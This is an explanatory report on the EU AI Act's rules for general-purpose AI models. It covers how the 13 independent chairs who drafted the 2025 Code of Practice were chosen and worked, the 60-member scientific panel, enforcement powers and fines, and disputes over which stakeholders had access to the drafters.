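# Independent experts in implementing the EU AI Act's general-purpose AI rules

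## Why does the EU use outside experts to apply its rules on general-purpose AI?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one of its chapters sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces that chapter and has twice brought in outside experts to help apply it. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary guide to compliance published on 10 July 2025. The Commission then appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, which advises on enforcement and can warn officials about dangerous models.

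The EU's lawmakers wrote companies' duties in broad terms, without specifying the steps needed to meet them. Someone had to work out those details within a year, and someone now has to judge whether companies comply. Much of the technical knowledge in this field is held outside government.

### The models and the two tiers of duties

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for members of the European Parliament, describes a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that has learned from very large quantities of data and can handle many different kinds of task. An AI system is the finished product that people use, and one model can be part of several systems, such as a customer-service tool, a translation app and a program that sorts job applications, often from different companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in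 the AI Act* says these models have separate rules because they form the basis for a range of downstream systems, so their safety matters well beyond the company that trained them.

The duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The statutory definition in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes providers that give the model away for free.

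Article 53 of the Act sets basic duties for every provider. It must keep technical documentation up to date, give companies that build on the model the information they need, publish a summary of the content used to train the model, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

Article 55 places further duties on a smaller group of providers because their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a risk of large-scale harm across the EU that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, these providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and the steps taken to correct them, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

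Regulators presume that a model belongs in the top tier when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion of these every second, would need about twelve days to reach that threshold. Training compute only hints at what the finished model can do, so the Commission can also place a model in the top tier by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other top-tier models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it looks at criteria such as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. The scientific panel's tasks include advising on this kind of classification.

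### Why the detail went into a code of practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk does not specify which tests engineers should run, how often they should repeat them or what result should delay a release. Marcelin and Apraxine make the same point about the copyright duty, which companies could meet by several technical means.

EU law usually handles this problem with harmonised standards, which are operational rules written by European standardisation bodies. The AI Act is a type of product safety law, and *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that such laws rely heavily on these standards. A manufacturer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume its product complies unless there is evidence otherwise. For general-purpose models, the standards did not exist when providers'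 duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and they are unlikely to arrive before August 2027.

Article 56 of the Act was meant to fill that gap. It requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The Office must aim for codes that cover at least the duties in both tiers, including how much detail the training summary needs, which systemic risks exist and where they come from, and how providers should assess and manage them. These measures must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk.

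The article is much less strict about who does the writing. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, industry, academia and "independent experts" may "support the process". This wording doesn't require the Office to have independent experts do the writing, but the Office chose to do so early on. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) went out in July 2024 to model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, rightsholders, civil society groups, academics and independent experts. The Office then appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups and turn participants' submissions into a text.

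There were practical reasons to have outside experts draft the Code of Practice. Marcelin and Apraxine describe parties with incompatible demands, with rightsholders asking for strict technical limits on the use of their works in training and providers asking for freedom to decide for themselves. A draft from the companies would have looked like self-regulation. Commission officials would have needed expertise in model evaluation, cybersecurity and copyright to write a draft, and they would have had little time. Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, a deadline the drafters missed by about ten weeks.

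They also worked under the threat, at least on paper, that the Commission could impose common rules of its own if the Code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. It would have done so through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts to apply an existing law. The Commission still has that power under Article 56 but did not need it, because it and the member states judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the deadline.

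### What a voluntary code is worth in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign must still meet all their duties under the Act. Signatories gain an agreed way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promised signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

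The Code has three chapters, which providers can sign separately. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the duties of all providers, and the Safety and Security chapter covers those of the top tier. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Marcelin and Apraxine report that Meta refused to sign any chapter.

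Signing the Code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. The EU's lawmakers stated this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Its preamble describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still examine whether the company does what it has promised.

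The Omnibus also removed an option that could have made the Code much stronger. When the European Commission opened the drafting process in 2024, it announced that it might approve the finished Code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawmakers removed this option in 2026 on the ground that a text with so little legal force did not need such approval, though older descriptions of the Code still mention it. The Code the 13 experts wrote is therefore likely to stay voluntary until standards replace or supplement it. It still matters a good deal in practice because most of the large providers have chosen it as their way of complying.

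### The institutions and the two expert roles

Four bodies share the work at EU level. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models day to day. The Commission has exclusive power over these models, according to the law firm Freshfields, and acts through the Office. A national regulator therefore cannot open its own case against a model provider under this chapter.

The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state and advises on how the Act is applied. Its view on the Code carried special weight, because the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when assessing whether a code is adequate.

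The Advisory Forum, whose members serve as stakeholders, gives the Commission and the Board the views of industry, civil society and academia. People often confuse it with the scientific panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity and may not work for or be under contract to an AI provider.

The scientific panel advises the AI Office, and national market surveillance authorities (the bodies that police products in each country) can also ask for its help. The European Commission wanted outside experts because few public authorities could keep staff with all the knowledge the panel needs. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission sought people with expertise in at least one of eight areas, including adversarial testing, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous cyberattacks, deceptive behaviour by models and the measurement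 of training compute. Lawmakers also appear to have worried that the AI Office itself would have too few experts, since the Omnibus calls for a "sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise.

One panel member, called the rapporteur, leads each task with help from up to two contributors. The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model, which the panel votes to send to the AI Office. The table compares the panel with the chairs.

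| | Chairs and vice-chairs of the Code | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft the Code from the contributions of providers and other participants | Advise the AI Office and national authorities; warn of systemic risks |
| Legal basis | Article 56, which lets independent experts "support the process" | Article 68 and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 |
| Number | 13 | 60, the legal maximum |
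| Term | September 2024 to July 2025 | 24 months, renewable |
| Pay | Unclear from the public record | Fees only for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks that the AI Office requests; travel costs |
| Formal power | None over adoption: the Commission and the AI Board judged the text | Can send a qualified alert by simple majority; with the support of a third of members, a rapporteur can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider |

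The chairs had much influence but almost no formal power. The panel has formal powers, but they have no effect without the AI Office, which can refuse a request for information and decides what to do about an alert. The pay rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) may matter too. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the fees cover only tasks that the AI Office has requested, so on a plain reading an expert who investigates a model unasked is not paid.

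### Enforcement and the calendar

For the first year the duties applied, but no one could force a company to meet them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request measures to make a provider comply. It may choose these experts from the scientific panel, so panel members could have a second role in enforcement. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the AI systems it supervises, such as a product that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

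The Commission can back up these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

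The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists maximum fines of 3% of turnover or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models, and 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices such as social scoring. Some press reports mistakenly give the 7% figure for general-purpose models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code take up their work |
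| 14 November 2024 | The AI Office publishes the first draft of the Code |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the rules for the scientific panel |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for the Code passes |
| 16 June 2025 | The Commission opens applications for the scientific panel |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board confirm that the Code is adequate |
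| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission announces the 60 panel members |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission can enforce them for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards for them were late. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

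## Who drafted the Code of Practice, and how were they chosen?

The AI Office chose the 13 drafters between 30 July and 30 September 2024 from academics and independent experts who had volunteered. It published its criteria at the start and short biographies of the drafters at the end, but did not say how many people had applied or why it preferred one applicant to another. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were asking about the procedure before the Office published the names.

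### Why the Code had independent chairs

The AI Office modelled the process on the EU's experience with an earlier code, on disinformation. Zenner and Kutterer (2024), in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, recall that many auditors thought the first version of that code, from 2018, let companies commit to the bare minimum. The Commission then pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Kai Zenner was head of office to the German MEP Axel Voss and took part in the technical negotiations on the AI Act. Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the firm Considerati.

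A group of MEPs also pressed the Office in a letter, telling it that it must involve civil society and academics in the drafting as well as companies. ANSA reported the letter on 11 July 2024 in *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), and the Office opened its call 19 days later.

### The call and its criteria

Applications were open for less than four weeks in the middle of the summer holidays and closed at 6 p.m. on 25 August. The form for joining the Plenary, the body of roughly 1,000 participants who could comment on drafts, also let academics and independent experts ask to be considered as a chair. They attached a CV and declared any direct or indirect interests connected with the Code.

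The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out three criteria:

- **Expertise** in the subject of at least one working group. Applicants could show it through professional experience, publications, degrees, research projects or awards.
- **Ability to do the job**, such as experience of merging comments from many parties or moderating large discussions. Applicants also had to be free for weekly work and "intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025.
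- **Independence**, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality.

The Office attached no weights to these criteria, and it introduced them with the word "include", which left room for others. When the names came out, the European Commission (2024) explained that the selection had prioritised expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. The last two had not been among the published criteria. Few people who knew Brussels would have been surprised, since Zenner and Kutterer had predicted in August that the Office would have to balance countries and genders, as the EU usually does. But an applicant who relied on the call alone could not have known that nationality and gender would count.

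Under the call, the Office alone would "select and appoint" the chairs and vice-chairs, with no role for the member states or the Parliament. The call set out a chair for each of four working groups and vice-chairs "as appropriate", but did not specify a total. Zenner and Kutterer expected eight people, perhaps with a ninth to coordinate, but the Office appointed 13.

The call's rules on EU presence strongly affected who took part. Companies that wanted to join the Plenary had to show existing or planned operations in the EU, and civil society and rightsholder organisations had to have a physical presence there. Academics and independent experts did not have to meet either requirement. They took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, so a professor in Montréal or California could apply on the same terms as one in Vienna.

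### The thirteen

The Commission announced the names on 30 September 2024, the day of the Plenary's first meeting. The first working group covered transparency and copyright, and had two co-chairs because those are separate subjects. The second covered identifying and assessing systemic risks, including testing models. The third covered technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity, and the fourth covered companies' internal risk management and the reporting of serious incidents.

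| Group | Name and role | Country given by the Commission | Post in September 2024 | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | Spain | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Human-centred AI |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | Germany | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt | Copyright law |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | US | Society lead at a Stanford centre for research on AI models | Societal impact of general-purpose AI |
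| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | France | Law professor, University of Ottawa | Law of AI, data and online platforms |
| 2 | Matthias Samwald, chair | Austria | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | AI in science and medicine |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Italy | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Standards for the most advanced AI |
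| 2 | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Germany | Independent systems designer | Evaluation of AI systems |
| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Canada | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila | Deep learning |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Italy and Germany | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin | AI policy and safety |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Canada | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge | AI research and policy |
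| 4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | Netherlands | Fellow, Stanford University | Technology policy |
| 4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Sweden | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | AI regulation |
| 4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Germany | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University | Technical AI governance |

Bengio, by far the best known of the group, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Schaake was the only former EU legislator, having sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019. Rajkumar and Reuel had not yet finished their doctorates.

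The call had also provided for one chair to coordinate all four groups and keep their drafts consistent. The Commission did not identify anyone in that role in its list.

### What kind of group it was

Ten of the 13 drafters were listed with an EU country, and the other three with Canada or the United States. The ten came from seven member states, and Germany appeared four times, counting Privitera's double listing. None came from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later, so central and eastern Europe had no drafter, although the Commission spoke of geographical diversity.

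Only four of the 13 drafters had their main post in the EU, in Alicante, Frankfurt, Vienna and Berlin. Eight had posts outside it: three at Stanford, two in Canada, two at Oxford and Cambridge, and Anderljung at a think tank in Washington. Zacherl worked for himself.

Five of the 13 were women, including two of the five chairs and co-chairs. The third working group, on technical measures, was all male.

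The group leaned towards computer science. Judging by their biographies, seven were mainly technical researchers or engineers, four worked on policy and governance, and two were lawyers. Both lawyers worked on copyright, so no law professor helped lead the three groups that turned the duties on systemic risk into commitments. That is a little odd for a text about complying with a law, although the AI Office had its own lawyers to consult.

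Chairs and vice-chairs in different categories had worked on the safety of advanced AI. It was a main theme in the biographies of five vice-chairs: Ziosi, Zacherl, Privitera, Rajkumar and Anderljung. Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 75 experts supported by 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Oliver sat on the report's advisory panel. Bengio was by then one of the most prominent scientists warning of catastrophic risks from AI, though his official biography left this out. The number of people with this background later led to claims that effective altruism, a movement in which some people prioritize such risks, had too much influence on the Code.

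A simpler explanation for at least some of it is that few people had practical experience of testing or regulating the most capable models, and many of those who did had gained it in Britain, which set up a government AI safety institute before the EU had an AI Office. Rajkumar co-founded that institute. Zacherl helped build its technical research team and the team that tests how well models act on their own. Anderljung had been seconded to the British Cabinet Office. Each of the three groups on systemic risk thus had one vice-chair with a background in the British government, although Britain had left the EU.

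Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, argues that very few people know about the most advanced AI, and fewer still about managing its risks, so having nine experts in the field run the safety groups was "pretty key" to what he considers a major success. Siméon Campos is not a neutral judge, because he founded SaferAI, an organisation that promotes this kind of risk management and that Kutterer also advised. But his point about scarcity is hard to dispute, and Zenner and Kutterer had made it before anyone was appointed, noting that many leading experts on AI safety were based outside the EU.

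The Office assigned nine drafters to the top tier of duties and four to the basic ones, two each on documentation and copyright. Assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon probably needs more specialists than designing a documentation form, but the copyright pair had to work on one of the most bitterly disputed subjects in the Code.

### What a chair did

According to the call, a chair's main task was to "synthesise" what others submitted, which in practice meant drafting the Code. The chairs produced a first draft from almost 430 answers to a public consultation, then revised it in three rounds. After each draft, participants could comment in working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also met the providers in separate workshops, set agendas, moderated the discussions and reported on progress.

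The Plenary had no vote on the text. Participants were supposed to look for common ground, and the Office wanted a Code that reflected their submissions "as far as possible" while still implementing the law convincingly. When a publisher and a model developer asked for opposite things, the chairs had to choose between them or find wording both could accept. Zenner and Kutterer therefore called them the "de facto pen holders", a larger role than that of an ordinary chair, who normally runs a meeting and leaves the text to its members.

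The chairs were less accountable than their influence would suggest. They worked under the AI Office, which had appointed them and oversaw the process, but the Office did not specify in its call who would prevail if it disagreed with them about a draft. Nor did it set a procedure for replacing a chair. The chairs also had to explain themselves to other bodies. The timetable on the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the Parliament invited the Office, chairs and vice-chairs to a meeting on 11 December 2024, and that the chairs met the AI Board's subgroup on general-purpose AI in January 2025, with another meeting planned for March.

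The drafts were publicly attributed to the experts. The European Commission published the third draft in March 2025 as "written by independent experts", and Oliver, Peukert and colleagues presented it under the names of all 13 experts, none of whom had dropped out by then. This suited the Commission, which could take credit for an open process without having to defend every sentence before it assessed the text.

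### What the AI Office did

The Office ran the consultation, checked who was eligible for the Plenary, coordinated the meetings and promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with participants. It also planned to hire a contractor to help with logistics and administration. The contractor's tasks could have included "consolidating inputs", so it may have sorted some comments before the chairs read them.

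The AI Office influenced the content more than the word "facilitate" implies. Under the call, the second working group was to base its list of systemic risks on a proposal by the Office. The Office also kept control of the politically sensitive template for the training-data summary. Participants in the Plenary could comment on it, but the Commission would adopt it separately, and the chairs could only add detail to it.

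### Time and pay

The Office said in the call that it would not pay chairs or vice-chairs, which leaves open how each of them funded their time. An unpaid post with weekly duties is much easier to accept for someone with a university or foundation salary and an employer who approves than for, say, a lawyer in private practice or an engineer at a small company. The group, which included professors, research fellows, doctoral candidates and a non-profit director, fits that pattern.

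The Office gave no figure for hours, but the schedule gives an idea of the workload. The chairs had 45 days from their appointment to the first draft on 14 November 2024. The second draft followed five weeks later, on 19 December. Participants had the first two of those weeks to comment, which left about three weeks to review the responses and revise the text. In January 2025, the working groups met in the week of the 13th, the provider workshops and the meeting with the AI Board's subgroup took place in the week of the 20th, and the Plenary held a summary session on the 27th.

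The chairs had signed up until April 2025 but served until July. Campos describes ten months of "pretty intense" drafting, with four drafts and more than ten workshops with providers on the safety side alone.

### The questions from Parliament

The Office had expected to name the chairs in mid-September but still had not done so a week before the first Plenary. On 24 September, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had pushed for using a code, had resigned the week before.

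Three MEPs put a written question to the Commission that same week: Voss of the centre-right European People's Party, the German liberal Svenja Hahn and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak. Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* reports that they asked how the Commission was choosing the chairs and how those people could deliver an adequate Code in so short a time. The Commission had not answered when it published the names a few days later. Parltrack's *Written questions of Axel VOSS* lists a question on the appointment of chairs and vice-chairs under 5 December 2024, which may be the September question, entered late, or a follow-up.

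The second half of the MEPs' question proved reasonable, since the drafters missed their deadline. The first half concerned the selection procedure, in which one office set the criteria, applied them and announced the result. The Commission's only explanation on the day of the announcement was the sentence about expertise, independence, diversity and balance.

It is less clear what the three thought about experts from outside the EU. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, they questioned the "international expertise" of the people who would lead the groups. They could have meant that too many of these people were foreigners or that too few were of world standing. The second reading fits their record better. Earlier in 2024, in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) asked the Commission about the top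 job at the AI Office and argued that it should go to an international expert with a proven track record. In August, Zenner, who worked for Voss, publicly urged the Office to appoint a significant number of experts from abroad.

He and Kutterer gave several reasons. The Act requires drafters to take international approaches into account, well-known names would lend the Code legitimacy, and companies from outside the EU would find it easier to accept. The last reason is plausible, since most of the companies concerned are American. They also wanted strong European representation, because they thought the Code should rest on EU values. The Office nominally provided this with ten drafters from member states, but most of them had built their careers at least partly elsewhere.

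### The chairs of the labelling code

The Commission used the same method for a second voluntary code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Work began in November 2025, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* covered the final text in June 2026. Independent experts again wrote the code, and the Commission and the AI Board again had to approve it as adequate before signatories could rely on it.

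The subject was much narrower. One section covers how companies that develop generative AI should mark its output so that computers can detect it, and the other covers when users of these systems should label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. Six experts drafted the code, down from 13 in 2024. More than 180 stakeholders gave input, or about 30 per drafter. The 2024 Plenary had more than 70 registered participants per drafter, but many of them may never have sent in a comment, so the two ratios aren't quite comparable.

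## Who could reach the drafters, and through which channels?

Everyone in the Plenary could send the chairs written comments, but only the companies the Code addresses regularly met the chairs in a smaller setting. The last public comment window closed on 30 March 2025, more than three months before the final text came out, and some of the largest companies reportedly saw the text during that gap. Campaign groups called this privileged access. Google complained instead that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. The Commission denied favouring anyone.

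According to CSIS, the AI Office at first leaned towards a closed process and opened it after public and political pressure. The law would have allowed a narrower process, since *Recital 116* in the Act's preamble lets the Office consult civil society "where appropriate" but doesn't oblige it to.

### From comments to text

The chairs drew on both the public consultation and a workshop with model providers on 23 October 2024 for the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Providers could therefore discuss the substance with the chairs three weeks before the draft was published.

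The three rounds of comments and redrafting that followed ran to this timetable.

| Version | Published | Written comments until | Scheduled meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | Working groups 18–21 November; Plenary 22 November |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Working groups 13–17 January; provider workshops in the week of 20 January; Plenary 27 January |
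| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | Working groups in the week of 17 March; provider workshops in the week of 24 March; Plenary 28 March |
| Final version | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None before publication for the full Plenary |

In January, written comments closed on a Wednesday, but the meetings on companies' internal governance and on copyright took place on the Thursday and Friday. Participants could no longer submit written comments on anything they learned there, while the providers still had a workshop with the chairs the following week.

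The first draft drew 354 written submissions (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). To read them all in the three weeks before the next draft, the chairs would have had to read about 17 a day, including weekends. In the second draft they mainly clarified the text, added detail and adjusted what they asked of each provider to its size. The third draft had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for the top tier. In its opening pages, the chairs admitted that it still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

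The Commission's timetable had no step for the chairs to explain why they had rejected a comment. Participants could compare successive drafts, but they could not tell from a change in the text alone whose comment had prompted it.

Four months passed between the last two versions of the Code, the longest gap in the process. The Code was due in May, but Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* reported that the Commission had postponed publication until early summer. A critical article on a law blog, MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, attributes the delay to the many comments on the third draft and mentions consultations with providers before the final version appeared.

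### What a Plenary member could do

The most detailed account of access is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. The two groups, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed confidential lobbying papers. The participants they quote come mostly from civil society and writers' organisations, and none is a chair. The account is therefore good evidence of how the process felt to people with little access, but weaker evidence of what the chairs did with the companies' arguments.

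Working-group meetings took place online. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, a tool that lets an audience vote for the questions it wants answered, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Sources told the campaigners that officials sometimes avoided controversial questions. Participants could react to speakers with emojis, but they had no chat function and couldn't unmute themselves, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression.

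Participants could ask for a speaking slot. According to MediaLaws, each meeting had ten preselected speakers for a group of about 300 people. Each group was to meet three times, so if that limit held throughout, it had about 30 slots in total. Everyone could also answer polls during the meetings, but the chairs chose the questions.

The voting tool probably helped participants who could organise. A question that mattered to novelists, for instance, needed votes from people with other concerns to reach the top ten. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. A trade association would not have needed to do this, because it already knows its members.

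Written comments were the most equal channel, since every Plenary member could use the same form. The form in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) had questions about the type of participant, the working groups it had joined and the parts of the draft it wanted to comment on, so replies would have been easy to sort by section and type of participant. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that outside consultants hired by the Commission reviewed or summarised written comments, so the chairs may have read some of them only in summary. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that the campaigners later complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants' ties to AI companies.

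### The workshops for providers

In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), the European Commission explained that, as the Code's main addressees, providers could discuss its content with the chairs in workshops as well as in the working groups. The chairs led the discussion and asked questions, some based on the companies' consultation responses.

The workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. To make up for this, the AI Office had promised to give the Plenary minutes. On 19 December, eight weeks after the first workshop, the Commission was still writing that participants would receive them. According to the campaigners' sources, participants had not received them by the end of April 2025. This finding rests on anonymous accounts, but it is one of the more serious ones because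 the minutes were the only protection the Commission had offered people outside the room.

The reported list of invitees included 15 US companies, nearly half the total, which implies a little over 30 invitees. The US companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European companies included Mistral AI from France and Silo AI from Finland.

By March 2025 the timetable had reached its fourth round of provider workshops. Civil society had long asked for its own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said that organisers told participants there that only minor changes were still possible. Her account is more specific than MediaLaws' claim that civil society had no such workshop, and it fits the chairs' plan, announced in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), to invite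 civil society organisations and downstream companies (those that build products on other companies' models).

### Meetings and papers outside the process

Companies could also go to the officials who ran the process. Google met the Commission privately in January 2025, when the second draft was out for comment. Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to member states, whose representatives on the AI Board would later have to judge the Code. A paper by the employers' federation BusinessEurope reached the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy. The US government's Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission.

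Member states had direct access to the chairs. The chairs presented the first draft to an AI Board steering group on 27 November 2024 and went to the full Board on 10 December. The steering group planned to meet again for each later draft. A company that failed to persuade the chairs could try to persuade a government to raise the point with them. A small charity could in principle do the same, but it would have had to find the right official in a national ministry while keeping up with the drafts.

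The most serious allegation concerns the months after March 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had retired as a Commission director that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. After publication, a group of MEPs made a similar claim, writing that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

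The opinion piece does not name its sources, and the MEPs were repeating what others had told them. But the two accounts agree with each other and with the consultations that MediaLaws mentions, so some providers probably saw a late version. It is much less clear how many did, or whether they could still get changes made.

| Channel | Who could use it | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation, from July 2024 | Anyone with an interest | Written answers before the first draft |
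| Working-group meetings | Plenary members, about 300 per group | Polls, questions ranked by votes, about ten speaking slots |
| Written comments | Plenary members | One form for each draft, open for two to four weeks |
| Provider workshops | A little over 30 invited companies | Discussion with the chairs in every round |
| Civil society workshop | Civil society organisations | One meeting, after the third draft |
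| AI Board meetings | Member-state representatives | Presentations by the chairs and discussion with them |
| Bilateral meetings with the Commission | Those who could get an appointment | Contact with the officials who ran the process |

### Were the companies favoured or outweighed?

At its January meeting with the Commission, Google said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Numerically, they did. Providers made up about 4% of the stakeholders, according to IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, an article arguing that they should have a larger role. Its authors had also written a study of the Code commissioned by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, according to IAPP's *Report offers drafting recommendations for EU's general-purpose AI code of practice*.

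Industry as a whole was the largest group of participants. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* puts its share at nearly half, and civil society's at 11%. Companies did not all want the same thing. For example, a firm that builds a medical app on another company's model benefits from detailed documentation, which the model's provider has to produce. Even so, charities in the Plenary had more reason than companies to feel outnumbered.

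The number of participants also mattered less than Google implied. Participants did not vote on the text, so even a thousand of them could not overrule the chairs, and head counts directly affected only the ranking of questions in Slido. Influence came mainly from persuading the 13 chairs, and a discussion in a workshop of some 30 companies was more useful for that than one Slido vote among 300. The campaigners' account of access was therefore more accurate than Google's.

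The Commission's reply was weak. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said no one had received "structural favouring" and all participants could take part "through the same channels". The first claim may be true, since extra meetings don't prove that the chairs gave the companies extra weight. The second contradicts the Commission's own announcement of October 2024, which offered providers workshops on top of the channels open to everyone.

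A better defence is that providers have a fair claim to some extra time, because they have to carry out the measures and know best what their testing teams can do and how long it takes. *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024), the study for the trade body CCIA, called for predictable rounds of exchanges between providers and the AI Office, with enough time for companies to gather information internally. Only providers can sign the Code, and it would have been of little use without signatories. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Office had included civil society without being obliged to and had given providers direct access in return.

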